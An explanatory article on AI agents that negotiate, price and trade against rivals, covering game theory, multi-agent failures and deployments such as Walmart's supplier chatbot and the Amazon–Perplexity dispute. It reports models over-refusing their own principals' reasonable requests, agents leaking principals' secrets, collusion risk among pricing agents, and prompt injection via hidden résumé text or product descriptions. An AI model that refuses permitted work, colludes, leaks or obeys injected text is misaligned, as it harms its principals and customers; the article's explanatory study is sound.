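# Competitive AI agents: how they negotiate, price and trade against each other, and how this differs from deploying one agent alone

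## What makes an AI deployment competitive

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that reads messages and instructions and writes replies, code or commands to other software. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Agents fix bugs, sort files, book travel and answer customers, and in much of this work nobody gains if the agent does badly. In other jobs the agent is up against another party, and its result depends on how that party reacts. Examples include haggling over a used car, setting a shop's prices next to a rival shop's and bidding in an auction.

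Competitive deployment is the use of an agent where another party with partly opposed interests responds to the agent's actions. This other party, which may be a person or software, is the counterpart. Solo deployment, which researchers often call single-agent deployment, is the use of an agent on a task where no opposing party adapts to it.

An AI deployment is competitive when the other party works for someone else, responds to what the agent does, and can gain at the expense of the person or organization the agent represents. A task that lacks any of these conditions may still be hard, but it isn't competitive. The two sides' interests need only conflict in part. A buyer and a seller, for example, usually both want a deal and disagree only over the price.

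### Four cases

A stock system that orders 200 boxes whenever the shelf count drops below 50 is ordinary automation. The supplier's interests differ from the shop's, but people negotiated the price once and wrote it into the system, and nothing the supplier does on the morning of the order changes it. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026), an industry working group's account of a prototype, argues that automatic purchasing works because the terms are fixed. When an agent instead settles price and delivery on the spot, against the agent of a company that wants the opposite, there is no agreed outcome to write down in advance.

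A coding or research agent is more flexible than a reordering rule, but it usually works alone. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe the usual arrangement as one user, a set of tools and a shared goal. The tools can be awkward and the task can be long. Still, a compiler rejects bad code for the same reasons every time, and it does not become stricter on learning that the programmer has a deadline. Li and Shi point out that developers have built most agent frameworks, training methods and benchmarks around this picture. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that argues with companies over the phone, so the complaint comes from someone with a product on the other side of the line.)

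Several agents with one owner are a less obvious case because they do respond to one another. Their interests probably agree, but common ownership does not guarantee it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say an owner might build such a team because parts of the task must happen at the same time, because one agent in charge of everything would be too complex to manage, or to have a spare if one fails. The team's members do not compete as long as their goals are identical, which means that they win or lose together rather than each pursuing the same prize for itself. An owner who scores ten sales agents on their individual sales therefore makes them compete, perhaps without meaning to. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that a supervising agent and the agents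 under it can end up with conflicting goals even when nobody designed any conflict, because a model may pick up aims of its own in training.

A retailer's buying agent that faces a vendor's sales agent meets all the conditions, as does an agent on the phone to a human sales representative. The same software can move between solo and competitive deployment without any change to its code. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) observe in *Magentic Marketplace* that today's shopping agents rest on an implicit assumption that nothing on the other side of the market is an agent. A shopping agent that compares prices on static web pages is in solo deployment, however much each shop wants the sale. If a shop adds an agent that reads the visitor's questions and adjusts its quotes to them, the deployment becomes competitive.

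### Best response and equilibrium

The difference has a simple mathematical form. Call an agent's way of acting, meaning the rule that gives its action in each situation, its policy. For a solo agent the developer's problem is to maximise

U(policy, environment).

The environment may be uncertain or random, but it does not rearrange itself to take advantage of the policy. A best policy therefore exists, at least in principle, and the developer can search for it by trial and error. For agent *i* among several, the payoff is

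u_i(own policy, others' policies).

In a competitive deployment, other people control part of what determines an agent's results. The best policy therefore depends on what the others are doing, except in special cases where one policy does best against every possible opponent. Some auctions are designed to create such a policy.

Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, addresses this with two ideas. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opposing strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no one can earn more by changing only their own strategy.

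In the tent purchase in MACH Alliance's prototype, the buying agent may pay up to $94 a tent, and one supplier's agent will go as low as $86. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept before walking away. The $8 between them is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. Suppose, for simplicity, that each agent can only hold firm or concede. The buyer's gain per tent comes first in each cell.

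| | Seller holds firm | Seller concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer holds firm** | 0, 0 (no deal) | 7, 1 (price $87) |
| **Buyer concedes** | 1, 7 (price $93) | 4, 4 (price $90) |

The buyer does best by conceding if the seller holds firm, which earns $1 instead of nothing, and by holding firm if the seller concedes, which earns $7 instead of $4. The seller's incentives are the same. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomness, at prices of $87 and $93, and each side prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random and hold firm three quarters of the time. Either choice then earns $1.75 on average, and the talks collapse 9 times out of 16. A developer can't tell from the table which agent to build, because one that always holds firm does very well against sellers who concede but earns nothing against a copy of itself.

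This is a mixed-motive situation because both sides prefer any of the deals to no deal but disagree about which deal is best. In a zero-sum situation, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The negotiation would be zero-sum if the sale were certain and only the price were undecided.

Two-player zero-sum games are easier for developers because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. Hammond and colleagues note that this lets designers build extremely strong players without studying the opponent. Mixed-motive games are harder because they often have many incompatible solutions. In the table, a buyer playing its part of the $87 equilibrium gets no tent from a seller playing its part of the $93 equilibrium.

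Hammond and colleagues judge that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are of this mixed sort. For example, in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games and were offered help from a language model as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. Roughly half of the gains from delegation went to the people who delegated and the other half to people who had not, apparently because the delegates made better offers to everyone. These were laboratory games, but such a spillover would be impossible if every gain were someone else's loss.

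### The book that cost $23 million

A much cruder pair of programs shows how the payoff of one policy depends on another. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper new copy was listed at $1,730,045.91. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted a copy, watched the page for more than a week and worked out the two sellers' pricing rules from the posted prices, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

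Once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules make commercial sense. Eisen supposed that profnath had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He guessed that bordeebook, which had far more customer ratings than most sellers, did not have the book and would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, with the 27% markup as its margin.

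Either rule is harmless when the rival's price stays put. Against a fixed price of $100, profnath's script goes to $99.83 and stops, and bordeebook's goes to $127.06 and stops. Together they form a loop. If bordeebook's price is *p*, then profnath's becomes 0.9983*p*, and bordeebook's next price is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *p* = 1.268429*p*.

Each round raises the price by nearly 27%, so after *t* rounds it is the starting price multiplied by 1.268429 to the power *t*. Eisen's figures fit this formula. Eight rounds from a recorded price of $3,536,675.57 give about $23,698,700, within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak he saw on 18 April. Starting from an ordinary price of $134.97, it takes 51 rounds to pass $23 million, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

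The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had looked, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.2706 times as much. A ceiling in either script would have prevented the runaway prices, and Eisen remarks that neither had one. But a careful owner who tested one script alone against last month's prices would have found no problem. Prices spiral upward if the product of the two multipliers exceeds one, and each owner knew only one of them. If both sellers had undercut by 0.17%, prices would have drifted down.

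### What changes once there is an opponent

Opponents that adapt make it harder for an agent to learn from experience. Q-learning is a standard method by which a program estimates from trial and error how much each action is worth. Under modest conditions, a program learning alone this way provably settles on the best policy. Hammond and colleagues report that when several Q-learners share a game in which their interests partly conflict, they can cycle without ever settling, because what each has learned about the others goes out of date as the others learn. The same group warns that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of tactics could be disastrously overconfident in a high-stakes deal. Most of the evidence here comes from small abstract games, though the point is old. *AI Mediators* (2025) recalls the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's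 Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A cooperative program did well there only if nobody had designed its opponent to exploit cooperation. The paper's later version, *AI Mediators* (2026), treats the choice of which agent to deploy as a separate game that firms play before bargaining starts.

Information also becomes something an agent can lose. A solo agent has little reason to hide its user's budget from a spreadsheet. A landlord's agent, however, can use the number. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, set up the problem with three parties: a principal, an agent and an opponent. The principal gives the agent some facts that it may disclose and others that the opponent could exploit. The agent may use all of them to decide what to do, but it must not let the second group out. Leakage is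 then the weighted share of private facts that the opponent can reconstruct from a reply,

L = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i,

where s_i runs from 0 to 1 with how recoverable fact *i* is, and w_i is 1, 2 or 3 according to how much harm it would do. In their tests GPT-5.5 revealed a renter's budget and lease constraints in a negotiation. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 58% on getting the task done and 37% on leakage. What makes this awkward is that the leaking reply may be honest, polite and useful to the person who receives it, which are qualities that developers normally train for.

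An agent that protects secrets by refusing to answer can fail the principal it represents. Li and Shi tested 13 models in conversations where a counterpart probed for secrets and the models' own principals made reasonable requests. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases. Three failed in more than half, almost always because they refused their own principal's requests. The paper tried written rules and a form of retraining, but these traded leaks against refusals without eliminating both. Secrets can also leak in unexpected forms. MACH Alliance's working group, which had written an automatic check for private figures, caught one leaking as "9.168k" and once in the wide digits used in East Asian typesetting.

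It is also harder to tell whether an agent has done well. A program can be tested, but a buyer normally never learns the lowest price the seller would have accepted. Paying $92 for a tent is good if the seller would have walked away at $91 and poor if the seller would have taken $86. In an early version of the MACH Alliance prototype, with no competitive rival supplier to play off, the buying agent settled at an average of $91.88 and paid its full $94 ceiling in 3 runs out of 20. Every deal was within the retailer's rules, and the working group noticed the problem only because it looked at the whole set of runs. Later, once language models did the suppliers' reasoning, five identical runs all ended at exactly the supplier's lowest price, because the suppliers had no reason ever to walk away. This was a simulation with invented companies, and neither result is much evidence of how good the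 buyer was. Results also depend on who represents the other side, so a model's score on solo tasks may be a poor guide to its score against rivals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where agents traded people's real belongings, those with the stronger model got better deals.

Finally, safety tests on one agent may not carry over to several. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) criticizes current methods for governing only how one model responds to one input. In the experiments behind *Position* (2026), every agent in a group worked under the same written standards, yet changing only the order in which they spoke produced large swings in the group's decisions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects similar findings under the phrase "Alignment does not compose", where alignment means acting as one's principal or developer intends. It also acknowledges that none of the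 studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so groups of better-aligned agents might have done better.

Whatever the answer to that question, two agents in a competitive deployment can fail to reach a deal that both their principals would have liked, even when each agent is perfectly loyal to its own principal, because the principals want different things. This is the "no deal" cell in the table, where neither agent has disobeyed its principal.

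### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when rival sellers cooperate to keep prices high.

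Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, one further trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. Drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance in America and to the left in India, so the two models could block the road by each following the rule it had learned. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating.

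They are less hopeful about the other two. They define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that could be changed to help somebody and hurt nobody. Lawsuits, overfished lakes and the failed tent sale all qualify. More capable agents might find better compromises, but they might also press their own side's advantage harder. Collusion could also grow with ability, since a skilled agent may discover that it is profitable, and there is evidence that even simple pricing algorithms can learn to collude.

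The fly book fits the scheme badly. Hammond and colleagues mention it in a footnote to their discussion of collusion in markets and later cite it as a simple feedback loop, which is the better description. High prices are the mark of collusion, but colluding sellers profit from them, and no seller was going to profit from a $23 million textbook. The report still covers such cases because it also lists seven "risk factors", including unstable dynamics and unequal information, that can cause trouble whatever the agents' goals are.

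### Old theory, new players

An economist might fairly object that all this is old game theory. Best responses and equilibria date from the mid-twentieth century, and two pricing scripts went wrong in 2011 without any language model. The old results also still apply. Economists proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Hammond and colleagues conclude that smarter agents may not prevent failed bargains, because the failures come from incentives rather than a lack of skill.

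With language models, people can compute less of the theory. The Amazon scripts exchanged one number a day, and a biologist could work out both strategies from a web page. An agent that writes messages can ask questions, cite a rival offer, claim urgency, bluff, or hide an instruction to the other agent in a product description. Its available strategies are all the texts it could write. The table above has four cells because it limits each player to two moves, and no one can draw up such a table for an open conversation.

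Language models are also general-purpose, whereas earlier bargaining and trading programs mostly did one job in one market. In Anthropic's trial, a single family of models negotiated over items as different as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. In the simulated marketplace that Bansal and colleagues built, agents search, negotiate and pay. This generality makes it easy to put an agent into a contest that nobody specifically prepared it for.

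Because each model has many copies, two agents negotiating with each other may be the same model with different instructions. Ordinary best-response reasoning takes the other side's choice as given, but some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy should expect the copy to choose as it does. In the tent example, both agents would then either hold firm or concede, and conceding is better because it yields $4 instead of nothing. Hammond and colleagues raise this reasoning as a possible route to cooperation between AI agents. It could also harm customers, because two sellers using the same model could both reason their way to a high price.

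## Where AI agents already face rivals

Software already competes with people and with other software in several ordinary lines of business. Some uses, such as bargaining with small suppliers and buying up concert tickets, are routine. Others, including haggling between a shopper's agent and a store's agent, are still mostly pilots or forecasts. In the table, "routine" means that people use the software in everyday business, whether or not it gets them good results.

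| Setting | Who opposes whom | What the agent usually faces | What it decides alone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier contracts | Large buyer against supplier | A person | Offers within preset limits, sometimes the final deal | Routine at some large firms |
| Online shopping | Shopper against store or platform | Web pages and blocking software | Search and choice, sometimes checkout | Live products; haggling only in pilots and simulations |
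| Payments between agents | Buyer of a service against its seller | Software | Purchases up to a spending limit | Launched June 2026; many uses still forecasts |
| Hiring | Applicant against employer and other applicants | Screening software, then a person | Wording of applications; on the other side, ranking | Routine |
| Health insurance | Patient against insurer | Claims software and staff | A draft appeal; on the other side, sorting of claims | Routine for insurers, small-scale for patients |
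| Tickets | Reseller against ticket seller and fans | Queues, purchase limits and bot detection | What to buy and when | Routine, often illegal |
| Retail prices and advertising auctions | Rival sellers or advertisers | Software | Prices and bids | Routine |
| Financial markets | Trader against trader | Mostly software | Orders within risk limits | Routine for conventional algorithms |
| Games | Player against player | People or software | Every move | Public matches |

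### Supplier contracts

Big companies typically spend 80% of their purchasing budgets with 20% of their suppliers, according to *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, an article by Remko van Hoek and Mary Lacity in MIT Sloan Management Review. Company buyers negotiate with those suppliers and offer the others a standard contract. Walmart now uses a chatbot from the negotiation software company Pactum to bargain with many of its suppliers in the second group.

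The buyer's staff choose the suppliers and write down which trades they would accept. They might pay earlier in return for a discount, or promise 60 days' notice before ending a contract. The chatbot then negotiates without them, offering these options to a person at the supplier, who can make a counteroffer. Van Hoek and Lacity describe the outcomes as deterministic, meaning that the software follows fixed rules. Pactum promises in *Capture savings* that anything outside the customer's limits goes to the customer's staff.

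Trading a discount for earlier payment can help both sides. Suppose a supplier borrows at 12% a year and Walmart at 4%. On a $100,000 invoice, payment 60 days sooner saves the supplier about $1,970 in interest and costs Walmart about $660. Any discount between those two figures leaves both better off, and the difference, roughly $1,300, is the surplus they are bargaining over.

The software's authority has grown. In 2023 Walmart used it only for smaller contracts for equipment for its own use, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes a later stage in which Walmart's AI agrees restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. By July 2026 Walmart, the shipping company Maersk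 and the phone company Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale and signing binding contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

The reported savings vary a lot. Walmart's three-month pilot reached deals with 64% of invited suppliers in an average of 11 days and saved 1.5%, according to a 2022 Harvard Business Review article summarised in Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023). The share of suppliers reaching a deal later rose to 68%. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Fortune (2021) that profitability rose by 2.8% to 6.8% per deal. Van Hoek and Lacity put Walmart's average savings from the chatbot at 7% to 10%.

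Van Hoek and Lacity also report larger sums, including over $7 billion of spending at Walmart's international arm and $1 billion a year at Maersk. Those totals cover every kind of automated negotiation, including e-auctions, in which suppliers bid against each other. Up to 150 suppliers have taken part in a single Walmart auction, which lasted about two hours. E-auction software runs the auction but doesn't bargain, so we can learn little about AI negotiators from these totals.

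The savings from Walmart's chatbot are weak evidence that it bargains well. Most of the small suppliers had never been able to negotiate with Walmart, so the savings were probably measured against standard contracts that nobody had negotiated. Mediocre human negotiators might also have saved money, if Walmart had been willing to hire thousands of them.

The suppliers' reported enthusiasm has a similar problem. In the 2023 report, nearly three in four preferred the chatbot to a person. An interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026) puts the figure at 80%, and Pactum advertises 85%. All three figures describe Walmart's suppliers, who have good reason to be polite about its chatbot if they want to keep its business. The follow-up surveys that van Hoek and Lacity cite used milder questions, and found that 67% of suppliers thought the system was easy to use and 83% liked being able to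 make a counteroffer.

So far, when a company uses a chatbot to negotiate with a supplier, the supplier is usually represented by a person. Genuine Cable Group, an American firm, was training a chatbot to negotiate with its suppliers, and its chief executive told van Hoek and Lacity that he expected his customers to use chatbots to negotiate with him. Deals between two companies' agents remain mostly a forecast, apart from prototypes such as MACH Alliance's tent purchase.

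### Shopping agents and their payments

A shopper's agent can search for products, compare them and sometimes pay, but it still mostly deals with web pages that list fixed prices. Consumers' agents have haggled with each other on a small scale, as in Anthropic's Project Deal.

Payment companies are preparing for agents to trade much more. On 10 June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, which lets agents buy from businesses and from one another, sometimes for fractions of a cent. In one of the company's examples, a florist asks an agent to build an online shop, and the agent buys a domain name, hosting and pictures within a budget.

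A business such as the florist approves a plan and a spending limit, and a program on a blockchain records both. The agent then pays each provider with digital vouchers. Providers collect the vouchers and submit them together for settlement, and Mastercard pays out in ordinary currency or in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks a currency. Each agent also carries a credential that lets sellers check whom they are dealing with.

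More than 30 companies backed the launch, including Stripe, Coinbase and Cloudflare. Mastercard published no transaction volumes with it, and an executive at Adyen, one of the partners, described such payments as "still in their early stages". The system can cap what an agent spends, but an agent with a $50 limit could still pay $50 for something the seller would have sold for $30.

### Amazon against outside agents

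A major dispute over shopping agents is whether a store must let them in. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. PPC Land reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In a letter on 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November.

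The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, forbids intentional access without authorization. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Comet's agent from customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered those accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order eight days later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

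On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the Assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon. They rejected a parallel claim under California law for the same reason.

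The ruling does not establish a general right to shop through an AI agent. The law firm Cooley's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers communicate directly with the store. The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, the test for a preliminary injunction, and left open claims for breach of a website's terms.

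On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so Amazon has no injunction against Comet. Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

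On 20 September, without waiting for a court ruling, Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment details. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

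Security may well be a real concern, but Amazon also has a commercial one. Constantin reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. A store that tailors its pages to each shopper loses that influence when software browses for them. In *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) considers it an open question whether shoppers want such agents at all and how the companies will share the money.

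### Job applications

Applicants and employers both gain from a good match, but each applicant wants to look as strong as possible and has to beat the other applicants. Chatbots have made applying much easier. LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute in mid-2025, over 45% more than a year earlier, as Kessler reported in *Employers Are Buried in A.I.-Generated Résumés* (2025). Employers use software to rank or filter applications, which gives applicants a reason to write for the software.

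Employers learn less from a polished cover letter when every applicant can produce one. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Before chatbots, a letter tailored to the job took effort, and effort predicted good work. In a simulation of the market without that signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation uses real bids and hires, but freelance jobs may be a poor guide to hiring for permanent ones.

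An applicant's choice of chatbot may also affect their chances of being hired. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to favor résumés they wrote. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. This advantage involves no deception, and applicants normally can't know which model an employer uses.

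Some applicants try to cheat the software by hiding instructions in white text that a person won't see. This is a form of prompt injection, which means turning an agent against its principal by placing text where the agent will read it. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, told The New York Times in 2025 that it finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, around a tenth of those it scans.

### Insurance claims and appeals

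An American health insurer decides whether to pay for treatment, and a patient who disagrees can appeal. Insurers have had software for this longer than patients have. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures. It passed the mismatches to company doctors, who signed off denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system was a fairly simple matching program and did not need a modern language model to produce denials at that speed. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was a way to pay doctors faster.

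The health research organisation KFF found that insurers on the federal marketplace denied 19% of in-network claims in 2023, and that patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials. Insurers overturned 44% of the denials that patients appealed. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, a tool that only gets more patients to appeal could be very valuable.

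Fight Health Insurance, a tool started by the software engineer Holden Karau, uses a denial letter and the patient's details to draft an appeal. Claimable charges about $40 an appeal and has reported winning around 80% of the cases it agreed to take. The patient normally reads and sends the letter, so these tools are closer to writing aids than to agents. Since January 2025, California has required insurers to have a doctor or other qualified professional make any denial on medical grounds. Laws like this limit what the insurer's software may decide alone, though doctors also signed Cigna's denials.

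### Ticket bots

Concert tickets often sell for less than some fans would pay, so resellers use bots to buy them first. Most of these bots are simple scripts that fill in forms quickly across many accounts. Ticket sellers respond with queues, identity checks and purchase limits, and the resellers adapt. When tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour went on sale in November 2022, Ticketmaster counted 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak. That total includes many requests from real fans.

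The BOTS Act of 2016 made it illegal in the United States to get around a ticket seller's purchase limits, but enforcement is rare. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued the ticket broker Key Investment Group. According to the complaint, the broker used thousands of accounts to buy at least 379,776 tickets in about 14 months. A month later the agency sued Ticketmaster, alleging that the company knowingly let brokers exceed the limits because it also earns fees on resales. If the allegation is true, the bots compete mainly against fans, who have no software of their own.

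Resale can do some good by moving a ticket from someone who was merely quick to someone who badly wants to go. Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, estimated from concerts in 2004 that about a third of this gain is lost to the effort people spend on getting tickets first and the costs of resale. Faster bots presumably add to that effort.

### Games

Machines first beat skilled people in direct competition at games. A backgammon program beat the world champion Luigi Villa in a short match in 1979, helped by lucky dice rolls, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Poker took longer because players hide their cards and bluff. A program that always bets big on good hands and small on bad ones soon loses to opponents who notice the pattern.

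The successful poker programs learned by playing against themselves and keeping track of regret, which is how much more another action would have earned than what the program actually did. If R(a) is the total regret for action *a*, counting negative totals as zero, the program next plays *a* with probability

R(a) / Σ R(b),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Say the totals are 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −20 for folding. The program then raises three quarters of the time, calls one quarter of the time and never folds. Counterfactual regret minimization applies this rule at every decision in the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program's average strategy over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium.

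Full no-limit poker has too many situations to work through in this way. Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm (2018) describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, first solved a simplified version that treated similar hands and bets as the same. It then recalculated its strategy in finer detail for the hand in progress, and overnight it computed better replies to the bet sizes its opponents had been using. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won more than $1.7 million in chips. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, even though the equilibrium guarantee no longer holds with more than two players.

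Diplomacy is harder in another way, because nobody can keep winning without allies and no promise is binding. Seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War, negotiating in private before they all reveal their moves at once. Because players both cooperate and compete, an agent trained only against copies of itself may settle into habits that make no sense to people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how Meta's team therefore made its agent, Cicero, plan around human behaviour.

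Cicero first predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It then looked for a policy π that maximised

expected score(π) − λ D(π, human policy),

where D measures how far π departs from a model of how people play. A large λ makes the agent imitate people, and λ = 0 makes it chase the score alone. Cicero fed its planned moves, and the moves it hoped for from its partner, to a language model that wrote messages to match. Other programs filtered out messages that were nonsensical or likely to hurt its position. Over 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game. Its opponents were players in an online league, so the result doesn't show that it could beat the world's best.

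General language models have since begun playing each other in public. In August 2025, eight of them played a chess knockout at Game Arena, a competition run by Google's data-science site Kaggle. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final, playing at roughly the level of a casual club player. Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, in February 2026. Google reported then that its own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess and Werewolf rankings. Newer models have replaced all of these. The tournaments are useful for comparing how general models perform directly against a rival, though specialised chess programs remain the sensible choice for winning at chess.

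### What there is to win, and who can afford an agent

These settings are better grouped by whether a deal can create surplus or only divide it, and by whether both sides can afford comparable agents, than by industry.

| | Both sides can afford comparable agents | One side usually can't match the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Surplus to create** | Contracts between large companies; digital services sold between businesses | Small suppliers facing Walmart; shoppers facing a large store; applicants facing an employer |
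| **Mostly a fixed amount to divide** | Two-player poker; trading between large financial firms | Fans facing ticket resellers; patients disputing a claim |

The boundaries are rough. Hiring creates surplus when it puts the right person in the right job, but only one applicant can fill a single vacancy. If all the applicants use the same chatbot, their letters can all improve without changing how anyone ranks. An insurance appeal mostly decides who pays a bill, but far more is at stake when the patient would otherwise go without the treatment.

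We have the least evidence from live use for the top left cell, where two well-equipped agents could look for a deal that suits both principals. The procurement results belong in the cell beside it, where a large company's software negotiates with a person.

Cheap models may close part of the gap with large companies, since a patient can now get a decent insurance appeal letter for $40 or less. But these companies have other advantages. Walmart chooses which trades its chatbot may offer, an insurer has records of millions of past claims, and Amazon can keep a shopper's agent off its site even if that agent runs on the same model as Amazon's own.

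## How two agents bargain over a deal

Suppose a seller will accept $60 or more for a second-hand desk, and a buyer will pay up to $100. The surplus is $40, and any price in between leaves both better off. At a price *p*, the buyer's share of the surplus is

(100 − p) / (100 − 60),

and the seller gets the rest. At $80 they split it evenly, and at $90 the seller gets three quarters. If their agents fail to agree, nobody gets any of it. Neither agent knows the other side's limit, so at the start neither can tell whether a deal is possible at all.

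### Writing the instructions

Each principal must first describe in words what they want. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a bargaining simulator that gives each agent a role, a reservation price, a formula for scoring deals and some standard advice on haggling. The seller posts a price, and the two agents then take turns for up to ten rounds. On each turn, an agent reasons in private and issues commands, which let it make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, wait or quit.

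Agents make offers through a separate command because ordinary talk is ambiguous. "These usually go for $70" could be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. Agents can also make mistakes in formal offers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had entered a price per unit as the total payment.

Gaps in the principal's instructions are a harder problem. A seller who writes "get a good price, but I need it gone by Friday" has stated two goals, but not how much money they would give up to sell a day sooner. The agent might lose a sale on Friday by holding out for another $5, or reveal the deadline to the buyer in its first message.

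Some systems check whether a deal is possible before any bargaining starts. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes NegotiateAI, a marketplace that four students designed for fresh produce. The marketplace compares growers' and buyers' terms on price, quantity, timing, location and quality, and opens a negotiation only if those terms overlap. This avoids talks that cannot succeed, but it also lets each agent infer that the other side's limit is one it could accept.

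### The opening offer

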